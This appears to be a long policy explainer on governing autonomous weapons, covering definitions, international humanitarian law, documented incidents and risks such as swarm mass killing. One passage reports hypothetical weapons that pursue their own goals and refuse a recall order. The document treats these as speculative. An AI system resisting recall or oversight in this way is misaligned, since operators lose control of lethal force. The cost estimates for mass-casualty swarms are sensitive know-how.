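# Choosing the form of governance for autonomous weapons

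## What are autonomous weapons, and which laws already apply to them?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The class is older and broader than the nickname "killer robots" suggests. It includes mines, ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and small drones carrying a camera and a cheap computer trained to recognise certain kinds of object.

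UN human rights rapporteurs and the campaign group Human Rights Watch began warning about autonomous weapons between 2010 and 2013. According to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), the systems then in service caused little public concern, and many governments saw the issue as one for the future. Governments have discussed it in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The Group of Governmental Experts, a body of CCW states, agreed in September 2026 on a description of these weapons and on elements of possible rules. In November, the treaty's review conference gave the group two more years and left open whether the rules should be legally binding, the Turkish news channel Anews reported.

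Possible responses to autonomous weapons include an outright ban, requirements for human control, export rules, and hotlines between armed forces. Which could help depends first on what counts as an autonomous weapon and what the law already forbids.

### The steps of an attack

Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on which steps of an attack a machine performs. In an attack on a tank, the first step is to find it, which means detecting that there is an object in the search area. The second is to identify the object, or establish whether it is a tank, a tractor or a burnt-out hull. The third is to select it from the objects within reach as the one to strike. The fourth is to engage it, which means applying force. The last is to assess what the strike did and whether to repeat it.

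The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) how a machine selects a target. A sensor measures heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, software compares the reading with a stored "target profile", and a match triggers the strike without anything like deliberation by the machine.

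| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Missile-defence gun | Loitering munition in autonomous mode | Drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Pilot, on video | Radar | Sensor, within an area people chose | Pilot |
| Identify | Pilot | Software | Software | Pilot, sometimes with software help |
| Select | Pilot | Software, while a crew watches | Software | Pilot |
| Engage | Pilot | Software, unless the crew stops it | Software | Software, in the final seconds |
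| Assess | Pilot | Radar and crew | People, by other means | People, by other means if the link is down |

The ICRC does not consider a remotely piloted drone an autonomous weapon just because it can fly itself from one point to another. An attack without soldiers on the ground does not necessarily involve autonomous weapons either. In 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, in reporting that people steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable operation in 2024.

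Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area before diving on a target, are harder to classify. An operator picks the target on some of them, while software can do so on others, and it is rarely clear from product descriptions which kind a weapon is. According to UA.News' *The Russians have begun using a new Kub-10ME kamikaze drone* (2026), the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov says the guidance system of its Kub-10ME helps to identify targets and steer the drone towards them. That description would fit either kind, and no independent source has confirmed the claims.

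Both sides in Ukraine routinely use terminal guidance. An operator finds and designates a target, and software keeps the drone locked onto it during the final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to The Decoder's report on the CSIS study, this raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and one maker sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. Because a person chose the target, the drone doesn't meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. If the operator instead lets the software look for anything in a category it was trained to recognize, much the same hardware does meet that definition.

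### What each definition lets in or leaves out

Meeting the definition does not in itself make a weapon unlawful. France and several other states made this point when they argued for a broad description, with prohibitions to follow in a separate part of the text. Delegates have spent years debating single words because no rule that relies on the definition applies to a weapon outside it.

The GGE on LAWS's draft of September 2025 described a system that can "select and engage" a target, and a few delegations wanted to add "identify". Varella (2025), who followed the session for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, explains in *Make It or Break It* that they meant different things by the word. Some meant recognising an object that matches a target profile. Any weapon that selects targets must already do that, so adding the word would change little. Others meant drawing up the profile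 itself. On that reading, a weapon would count only if it could write its own target description, which would exclude many existing autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), reads "identify, select, and engage". RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that by March 2026 the dispute had moved to the precise wording of the function. Because the draft requires a system to perform all three tasks, a state could argue that a weapon falls outside the definition if a person performs one of them.

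States have long disagreed about the word "lethal". China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among those who wanted to keep it because it is in the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and others replied that death is an effect of using a weapon and that the law of war does not distinguish between lethal and non-lethal weapons. Taken literally, the word could exempt a system built to destroy unmanned radars, or one that injures people without killing them. The December draft keeps "lethal" but removes most of its limiting effect by adding that a system still counts if its use need not cause loss of life.

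The ICRC's definition covers weapons with or without artificial intelligence, including mines and other crude devices. A rule limited to AI would miss those devices and start a new argument over what counts as AI. Much military AI also falls outside the definition. The ICRC treats decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets or actions to people who then formally decide, as a separate subject. An officer who approves a hundred computer-generated targets in an afternoon is therefore not using an autonomous weapon under this definition, however little he checks them.

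The description that states adopted in September 2026 depends on what a system can do. In an automatic transcript that the United Nations published, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said for the record that what matters is what a system "is capable of", and that the group had declined to define it by purpose or primary function. A loitering munition with an autonomous mode should therefore count even if its makers intended an operator to pick the targets. He also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group. Personnel who pick out a particular formation and send a weapon against it have determined the targets themselves, but the description applies if they send it against a class of objects and the system determines which ones to strike.

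### Use on the battlefield in 2026

Autonomous defensive weapons are in routine and undisputed use, including close-in guns, active protection systems on vehicles and some loitering munitions. The ICRC finds that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and with an operator watching. Mines are the main exception. Attacks by drones that pick their own targets on land are much harder to establish because, as Anews notes, public information often does not show what part people played. The best-documented case is a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes from a New York Times investigation. Operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front without designating a target. The software of one probably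 chose the propane tanks, but the drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people. The drones had cameras but no antenna for reaching an operator, and specialists could read the code that specified what to attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The wreckage evidence comes from Ukrainian officers and investigators, who belong to one side of the war, so calling the case "confirmed" would be a little strong. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, calls the same strike only partly autonomous because people chose the general area, but that choice does not matter under the ICRC's definition, since nobody chose the object. Other cases rest on reports or claims. Ukrainian analysts concluded that Russia's V2U drone, in the field since early 2025, selects targets by itself, which is hard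 to reconcile with the CSIS finding, reported in 2026, that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. A former Ukrainian defence minister claimed a similar success in Crimea, and autonomous quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly used near Bakhmut may simply have followed a programme. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but also that a human decides to use the technology.

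### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them as it does to every other weapon, and it imposes duties on states and people. The December draft of the experts' text adds explicitly that machines do not bear these duties.

Autonomous weapons make it harder to say when the user must judge whether an attack is lawful. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone judges a target and strikes it within moments, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon activates it without knowing exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, so by then the user must have established that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The CCW's rules on mines offer some support, since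 several of them apply from the moment someone lays the mine. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but if it begins only when an object sets off the weapon, no human is making a judgment at that moment, and it is hard to see who would be carrying out the legal duties.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. If an army sets drones to strike the type of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over, the drones may also strike families fleeing in trucks of the same shape. A target profile based on a type of enemy submarine is much safer, because a merchant ship is less likely to match it. The ICRC therefore separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that are military only while they are used for military purposes. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental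 Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while but has gone back to carrying civilians before the strike. People are even harder to classify, because a soldier raising his hands to surrender and one about to shoulder a rifle can produce similar sensor readings.

The rule of proportionality prohibits a strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A loitering munition might search for one type of missile launcher for three hours. When the user activates it, the launchers are in open fields, but two hours later one is parked beside a block of flats. That launcher still matches the target profile and is still a military objective, but striking it may now be unlawful. The military advantage can also change, for instance if the enemy has begun to retreat. Software that recognises launchers does not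 measure civilian harm or military advantage, so the user has to foresee both or keep the search so short that neither can change much.

Precaution means taking every feasible step to spare civilians, by verifying the target, choosing the weapon and timing to limit harm, and calling off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. The crew of a missile-defence gun can stop it if an airliner strays into range. A drone with no radio link can't be called back, so its users have to take their precautions before launch, by limiting the flight time, picking an area without civilians and fitting a mechanism that disarms the drone when that time runs out. If these precautions are not enough, they must use a different weapon.

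Some weapons are always unlawful, including any that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Chemical weapons and blinding lasers are also illegal, even when a computer fires them. Governments disagree on whether these rules are enough. Russia told a United Nations preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, while the ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law.

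### The weapons review and its limits

The weapons review is the main legal check before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The state that develops or buys the weapon conducts the review, and no outside body has to approve the result. States outside the protocol have no such treaty duty. Türkiye, one of these states, accepted the experts' paragraph on legal reviews in September 2026 on the understanding that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations.

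Reviewers of an autonomous weapon need to know whether its target profile describes only military objectives, whether its sensors detect what the profile requires, how reliably its software responds and how accurately it strikes. They judge the weapon in its normal or expected circumstances of use, and the commander still has to judge each particular attack.

This procedure is harder to apply to software because each approval covers only one version. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that developers train targeting software on thousands of images of a category such as "military truck" or "person". New training can therefore change what a drone attacks even if its airframe, warhead and camera stay the same. The December draft calls for a new review after any modification with a "significant impact" on targeting or on the expected effects,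 but lets each state decide what is significant. It also calls on states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during an operation.

Unpredictable behaviour is a more serious problem. If reviewers cannot explain why a system responds as it does, they can infer little from good test results about untested conditions, and an enemy will try to create such conditions with decoys and false signals. In swarms, many drones react to one another, so designers may be able to predict only the probabilities of different behaviours. The ICRC concludes that such machine-learning weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature. That may be too broad, since gunners also know the spread of their shells only as a probability. But gunners have measured that spread under conditions close to those of use, and it is doubtful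 that anyone could do the same for a swarm facing a new enemy. A mid-2026 draft of the experts' report therefore called for tests in realistic and variable environments.

*New types of weapons need new forms of governance*, a 2018 opinion post on the ICRC's blog that does not state the organisation's official position, argued that Article 36 reviews, export controls and disarmament treaties were all poorly suited to fast-changing systems. It proposed adding looser networks of officials and companies, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether these would work for weapons.

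### Where a rule can intervene

The review comes early in a weapon's life, and other rules can take hold later. There are five points at which a rule can apply:

- Development: what engineers may design, which tests they must run, and when lawyers review the result.
- Possession: whether armed forces may buy, stockpile or keep the weapon.
- Transfer: who may receive the weapon, its parts or its software. The Arms Trade Treaty already covers trade in autonomous weapons.
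- Use: against which targets, where, for how long and under whose supervision.
- Response to incidents: who investigates a wrongful strike, who reports it and who answers for it.

A single treaty can cover several activities, as the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines does by banning their use, stockpiling, production and transfer. The December draft on autonomous weapons was firmest on use, prohibiting the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring weapons only if those weapons cannot be used lawfully at all. It used "should" for testing and review. It said that states "must" have effective means of investigating incidents, but these were to be internal, so each state would investigate its own strikes.

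## What risks do autonomous weapons create?

Opponents of autonomous weapons fear harms ranging from a missile battery shooting down a friendly jet to a government turning armed drones on its own citizens. Such shootdowns have happened, and investigators have published their causes. There is no documented case of a government using autonomous weapons for repression, so that worry rests on argument. Researchers also expect some failures because of how targeting software behaves in tests, though there are few documented examples from war. Each risk starts with the conduct of a person, who may be an engineer, a commander, a head of state or a smuggler.

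### Mistaken and unlawful attacks

The best-documented mistakes involve the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American batteries engaged eleven targets. Two of these were friendly aircraft, and three airmen died.

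On 22 March 2003, a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a summary of the US Central Command inquiry, the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed. Commanders then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could keep tracking targets in automatic mode but could not fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that crews prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile hit the jet and killed its pilot.

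This account of the second accident comes from Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode. The Patriot's automatic firing logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At lower altitudes, among friendly jets, the same logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley has an interest in being proved right, but the official findings on the Tornado are consistent with his account. The other nine engagements destroyed Iraqi missiles. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" despite the accidents.

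Some other well-known accidents are poor evidence about autonomy. In October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun swung 90 degrees during an exercise and fired eight shells in two seconds, killing nine soldiers and wounding 15. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported that a military board of inquiry and the police traced the accident to a broken mechanical part, though people often blame the gun's software. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s without killing anyone. Days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) could not establish whether a Patriot battery or a fighter jet had fired, or whether software was at fault.

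The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, which killed three civilians, has a different cause. According to *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, investigators found that the Russian developers had trained the drone to recognise civilian objects, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. If that is correct, the software may have picked the kind of target its developers wanted, and the drone then missed it. More accurate recognition would not have made the choice of targets lawful. Investigators could establish how the drone had been trained only because its computer was not encrypted, as Hindustan Times notes. Without that evidence, the strike would have looked like one by any other drone.

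In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes ten drones that struck a selected area near Bakhmut, reportedly killing at least two Russian soldiers. The article quotes the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Killing enemy soldiers is generally lawful in war, but "everything" could include a soldier who is surrendering or a farmer who has stayed behind. The drones may only have followed a programme, so the case is better evidence of how the weapon's makers think about it than of what its software can do.

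### Unpredictable behaviour in new conditions

Good test results can be misleading because developers usually split one collection of data at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other, as Colijn and Podar (2025) explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The test images therefore resemble the training images. A high score shows that the software can recognise similar images, but it is much weaker evidence that the software will work in a different landscape or against an enemy who has changed uniforms since the data was collected.

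Software can fail even in conditions that it was trained for. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time the developers adjust it to do better in those tests, they may make it worse in the tropics. They might not notice, because it is hard to tell which features of an image the software relies on. An operator may then trust a system that has begun to fail.

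These problems are well documented in civilian AI, and weapons probably have them too. Some other predictions are much more speculative. Colijn and Podar imagine one weapon that attacks fireworks and building sites because its goal is to reduce gunfire noise, and another that refuses a recall order because it has to "defend at all costs". They offer no evidence of such behaviour in weapons beyond these invented scenarios. The scenarios also assume software that pursues goals, whereas Hindustan Times describes Russia's approach as a narrow classifier, trained to recognise a single class of object and able to run on a consumer computer. Such a classifier can mistake a bus for a lorry, but it has no goal that would lead it to resist a recall.

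### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, because they do not tire or panic and need not shoot first to save their own lives. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), which draws on a Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, defends human judgment, but its title is a reminder that this judgment also fails. Even some opponents of autonomous weapons accept part of the claim. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against them, but he grants in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that small armed drones could be far more selective than other weapons capable of mass killing. He thinks their makers could "relatively easily" rule out attacks on children and the wounded. That is optimistic, because a surrendering soldier and a fighting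 one can look very similar to a sensor.

There is fairly good evidence that software helps drones hit their targets. Terminal guidance has raised hit rates considerably in Ukraine, so a warhead aimed at a tank is less likely to hit a nearby house instead. But people chose those targets, so the hit rates don't measure how well software chooses them.

The evidence on software that helps to find targets is less encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined American strikes in Somalia after December 2017, when the Pentagon introduced Project Maven, which uses software to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. He found that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. He also describes a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha, which a commander ordered after Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had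 missed. The strike killed two men, and a third, a passenger named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said that all three were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven is a decision-support system, and the number of strikes it assisted is secret, so other changes in the Somali campaign could explain the rise in harm. Still, the study does not support the view that better detection reduces civilian deaths.

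For autonomous weapons to spare civilians, the software would have to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets at least as well as soldiers in the same place, even when the enemy tries to fool it. Commanders would have to give it narrow target profiles and small search areas. The weapons would also have to replace more harmful ways of attacking. A drone that picks out individual tanks is an improvement on shelling a whole village, but possibly not on a missile fired by a crew who watched the tanks for an hour. The number of attacks also could not rise enough to cancel the gain. If software halves the civilian deaths per strike but the army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. These conditions seem easiest to meet against radars and warships, and hardest against people in towns.

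### Nobody to answer for a wrongful death

Even if autonomous weapons made fewer errors, it would still be unclear who is responsible for the errors that remain. An engineer may have trained the software years earlier, an official approved it, and a commander launched the weapon according to the manual. Each can truthfully say that they did not choose the victim or expect the result. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and therefore fails to cover this kind of killing.

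The Patriot accidents illustrate this. Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedures, and found no negligence. After the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He blamed the Army for cutting training and using less experienced crews after the 1991 Gulf War. According to press reports in the AI Incident Database, the military took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said that he did not hold the "young men" responsible.

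Autonomy does not always produce such a gap. In the Zaporizhzhia case, somebody decided to train a drone on petrol stations, and somebody launched it towards a city. If those decisions were unlawful, the obstacle to punishing them is that Russia is unlikely to hand anyone over, which would also be true if the drone had been piloted. The gap is widest when competent people follow sensible procedures and the software fails in a way that nobody foresaw. Accidents with ordinary weapons can also leave nobody to blame. The South African defence minister complained that the gun's manufacturer had not reported a similar failure in another country. The public sees the strike but seldom learns that an inquiry held nobody responsible. Autonomy increases the number of cases in which no person made the fatal choice, and it gives people who did make that choice a convenient excuse.

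### The moral objection to machines that kill

Many people would object to letting a machine decide whom to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers and a named officer answered for each one. In November 2026, a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that autonomous weapons could reshape warfare in ways that "undermine human dignity". The objection is that the victim dies because a sensor reading matched a profile. No one considers whether this particular person should die, and no one is in a position to show mercy. Colijn and Podar make a similar point from an engineering perspective, arguing that the software can work only if people are first turned into objects in categories.

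One reply to the dignity objection is that older weapons show no more respect. A gunner who shells a map square never sees the people in it, and nobody chooses whom a mine kills. Defenders of the objection can answer that it applies to shelling and mines too, but they then need to explain why autonomy deserves a special rule. Another reply is that if human decisions led to more civilian deaths, insisting on them would sacrifice some people for the dignity of others. Aguirre calls it "a deep moral error" to delegate the decision to kill, but he also says that such concerns are not foremost when he compares the overall expected harm.

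No experiment can settle this disagreement, and better software would not resolve the objection. The objection applies to weapons aimed at people, and hardly at all to a gun that shoots down missiles. The governments that choose to field autonomous anti-personnel weapons are responsible. People can understand the objection without technical knowledge, which makes it one of the more visible concerns even where nobody has yet been hurt.

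### A lower political cost of going to war

Governments that send soldiers abroad have to answer to the public for those who are killed. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons would remove much of this restraint. They assume that the weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would. Even so, a strong state could attack a weak one with few losses of its own and little opposition at home. Two strong states might start small clashes more readily, and some of those could grow into larger wars. The weaker side, unable to kill many enemy soldiers, might turn to terrorism against civilians in the attacking country. The public would also learn less about the fighting because fewer soldiers and journalists would be there.

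According to this argument, more capable weapons increase the risk because they can replace more soldiers. A technology that halves the deaths in each war increases total deaths if it more than doubles the number of equally large wars.

Aguirre makes a related calculation about nuclear war. Let *D* be the deaths avoided by replacing soldiers with machines, *N* the deaths in a nuclear war, and *p* the resulting increase in the probability of nuclear war. On average, the replacement causes more deaths than it prevents if *p* × *N* is greater than *D*. If *D* is 50,000 and *N* is one billion, an increase of 0.005 percentage points would cancel the benefit. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows whether *p* is positive, or how large it is. The same formula would also count against body armour if the armour made leaders slightly more willing to fight.

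There is little direct evidence that governments start wars more readily when machines replace their soldiers. Aguirre cites the United States, which has shown little reluctance to strike targets in certain other countries with remotely piloted drones. This is a reasonable precedent for small attacks but a weaker one for invasions. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so casualties do not restrain every government. Cheap machines can also help a small country defend itself, which may deter an attacker. The argument is plausible for democracies choosing to fight weaker opponents and much less certain in other cases. The public can hardly see this risk, because nobody can identify a particular victim of a war that would otherwise not have begun.

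### Mass killing by cheap swarms

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, concludes that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction because they could kill very large numbers of people and could not adequately tell civilians from soldiers. One person might be able to launch as many drones as they could afford, whereas killing as many people with guns would take an army.

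Aguirre's widely quoted estimate assumes that a tiny drone costs $100 to mass-produce and that half the drones kill someone, so each death costs $200. He doubles this to cover delivery, which gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. The drones might fit into one shipping container. He compares such an attack with a nuclear strike on central San Francisco, which might kill 200,000 people but would require a weapon that costs billions to develop.

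The short range of cheap drones is a serious obstacle to using them for mass killing. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a reader replying to Aguirre estimates that a $100 drone has a range of only about 100 metres. In a dense city with 20,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, a circle of that radius contains around 600 people, so killing 100,000 would take more than 150 launch sites. Drones that fly several kilometres would avoid this problem, but the same reader says they cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. At $1,000 per drone, Aguirre's method gives $4,000 per death, or $400 million for 100,000 deaths.

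Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophes, dispute the comparison between drone swarms and nuclear weapons. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million. If it killed 200,000 people, that would be roughly $25 per death, not counting the aircraft or the development programme. A state that already has such bombs gains little from a swarm. They also doubt that anyone could make enough drones, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. They also report that about five million consumer drones were sold in 2020, but on Aguirre's assumptions two million drones would be enough to kill a million people. Maas and colleagues treat a million deaths across several regions as the threshold for a global catastrophe and think swarms are unlikely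 to reach it soon, though they accept that swarms could in principle cause mass casualties in cities.

More recent figures fall between the rival estimates. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says in *What happens when war gets automated?* that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. It does not show how it obtained this figure, and people choose the targets of most such drones. A soldier in a trench is also harder to reach than a crowd in a square. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* says that 31 homemade drones costing about $200 each did millions of dollars' worth of damage to a Russian base in Syria, though this was far from mass killing.

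Defences would also matter a great deal. *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that shipments would cost terrorists millions of dollars and that governments would tighten their borders after finding the first one. A truck or ship that released drones near a coastal city would be harder to stop. Kallenborn expects states to keep relying on nuclear weapons for deterrence, since an enemy can defend itself against drones in many ways.

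Aguirre and Kallenborn appear to disagree about whether swarms can discriminate because they are talking about different abilities. A camera may sort people by uniform, skin colour or a face in a database, but none of these reliably shows whether a person is a lawful target. A swarm could therefore be unable to comply with the law of war but still be quite effective at killing members of one ethnic group. Aguirre fears that this selectivity would make swarms more likely to be used than nuclear weapons, because the attacker could tell himself that the victims deserved it and then occupy an undamaged city.

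No swarm has yet killed people on anything like this scale. Founders Pledge cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 75 percent chance that such weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. The attack in Aguirre's estimate would kill two thousand times as many people as the forecast's threshold of 50.

### Repression and the seizure of power

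A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Aguirre points out that a weapon able to disobey its user would be dangerous, but one that always obeys removes this barrier to atrocities. A few people who commanded enough of these weapons could suppress an uprising or carry out a coup without persuading thousands of others to take part. Facial recognition would let them target organisers instead of shooting at random. Simmons-Edler and Badman's 2024 paper also identifies sabotage as a danger, because anyone who gains control of the machines, lawfully or not, gains control of the army.

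This remains an argument, and the size of the risk is hard to judge. A drone force still needs people to maintain, arm and launch it, and they can also refuse. Aguirre himself is unsure whether autonomous weapons would make repressive states more or less stable. Maas and colleagues are sceptical that swarms pose a risk of global catastrophe, but they list mass repression and genocide among the cases that need more research. The danger is difficult to see in advance because a government can buy the weapons for border defence and later use them against its own people. Much of that use would also fall outside the law of armed conflict, which does not govern ordinary policing.

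### Spread and escalation

Armed groups can obtain autonomous weapons by buying or stealing them, or by adding targeting software to commercial drones. Suppliers, smugglers and governments that arm their allies are among those responsible. Armed groups in Syria have carried out a coordinated attack with homemade drones, but this does not show that they can build weapons that choose targets.

Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict between states without anyone intending it. Simmons-Edler and Lushenko's 2025 paper describes a hypothetical armed machine on a tense border that interprets warning shots as an attack and fires back. If the other side has similar machines, the exchange could escalate faster than the people in charge can respond. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* recounts a faintly similar incident. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot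 battery locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery. The incident went no further because both belonged to the same armed forces.

Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* distinguishes "flashy" problems from "boring" but neglected ones. It places automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, among the neglected ones. Founders Pledge has a stake in this distinction because it recommends that donors concentrate on risks between major powers, but a risk's visibility is clearly different from its severity. In the table, "observed" means that the harm has occurred with an automated or autonomous weapon, "inferred" means that researchers expect it from the behaviour of similar software, and "argued" means that the case rests mainly on reasoning.

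| Risk | Whose conduct produces it | Stage at which it arises | Visibility of the harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken attack | Developers who test too narrowly; commanders who trust the system too far | Development and use | High once people die, though the software's part may stay hidden | Observed with the Patriot; inferred for newer software |
| Unlawful attack | Those who choose the target profile and the area | Development and use | High | Observed at Zaporizhzhia, on Ukrainian evidence |
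| Nobody answerable | Armed forces that investigate themselves | Response to incidents | Low | Observed in part after the Patriot accidents |
| Machines deciding to kill | Governments that field weapons against people | Possession and use | High, because it is easy to picture | Argued |
| Lower cost of going to war | Political leaders | Possession and the decision to fight | Very low | Argued |
| Mass killing by swarms | States or groups that build and launch them | Development, possession and use | High in public imagination, with no case so far | Argued from cost estimates |
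| Repression or seizure of power | Rulers, commanders or whoever takes control of the weapons | Possession and use at home | Low beforehand, high afterwards | Argued |
| Spread to armed groups | Suppliers, smugglers and state sponsors | Transfer | Low until an attack | Observed for simple drones; argued for autonomous ones |
| Accidents and escalation between states | Rival armed forces that deploy close to each other | Use | Low until a crisis | Inferred and argued |

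## How can a form of governance be matched to a risk?

A government that worries about all nine risks still has to choose which rules to negotiate, and with whom. Researchers have worked on parts of this problem, such as why some past agreements held and which stages of a weapon's life a rule can cover. Combining their work gives four questions to ask about each risk, though no single author sets them out in this form.

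- Whose conduct produces the harm? It may be a government, a company, a commander or a smuggler, and a rule addressed to one of them may mean nothing to the others.
- At which stage can somebody interrupt that conduct? The choices are development, possession, transfer, use and the response to incidents.
- Do those actors gain from restraint if others also hold back? If they do, they have a reason of their own to keep the rule.
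- Can others see a breach in time to respond? If not, even a state that wants the rule may break it for fear that its rival already has.

### Why some agreements hold

The last two questions come mainly from research on the history of arms control. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists more than forty attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used, even if some states cheated. In their view, success depends on whether states want the restraint (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility).

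A weapon's desirability is the balance between its military value and its "perceived horribleness". Its military value is high if it does something no other weapon can do or gives its owner a decisive advantage. It is perceived as horrible if it causes needless suffering, cannot easily spare civilians, threatens the political order or makes a crisis more dangerous. Military value usually outweighs horribleness. For example, the nuclear powers keep their nuclear weapons, even though most states have given up poison gas, which is far less horrible.

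The feasibility of an agreement depends on four things. States need to know clearly what they may and may not do, and "no gas" is clearer than a list of permitted uses. They also have to be able to comply. Submarine crews could not safely follow rules that required them to surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them. States need a way to find out whether others comply, through inspections or their own intelligence. Finally, an agreement is easier to reach if only a few states need to join, provided they include the ones that make or use the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth add that earlier agreements make later ones on similar weapons easier, and that new technology can undo an existing agreement.

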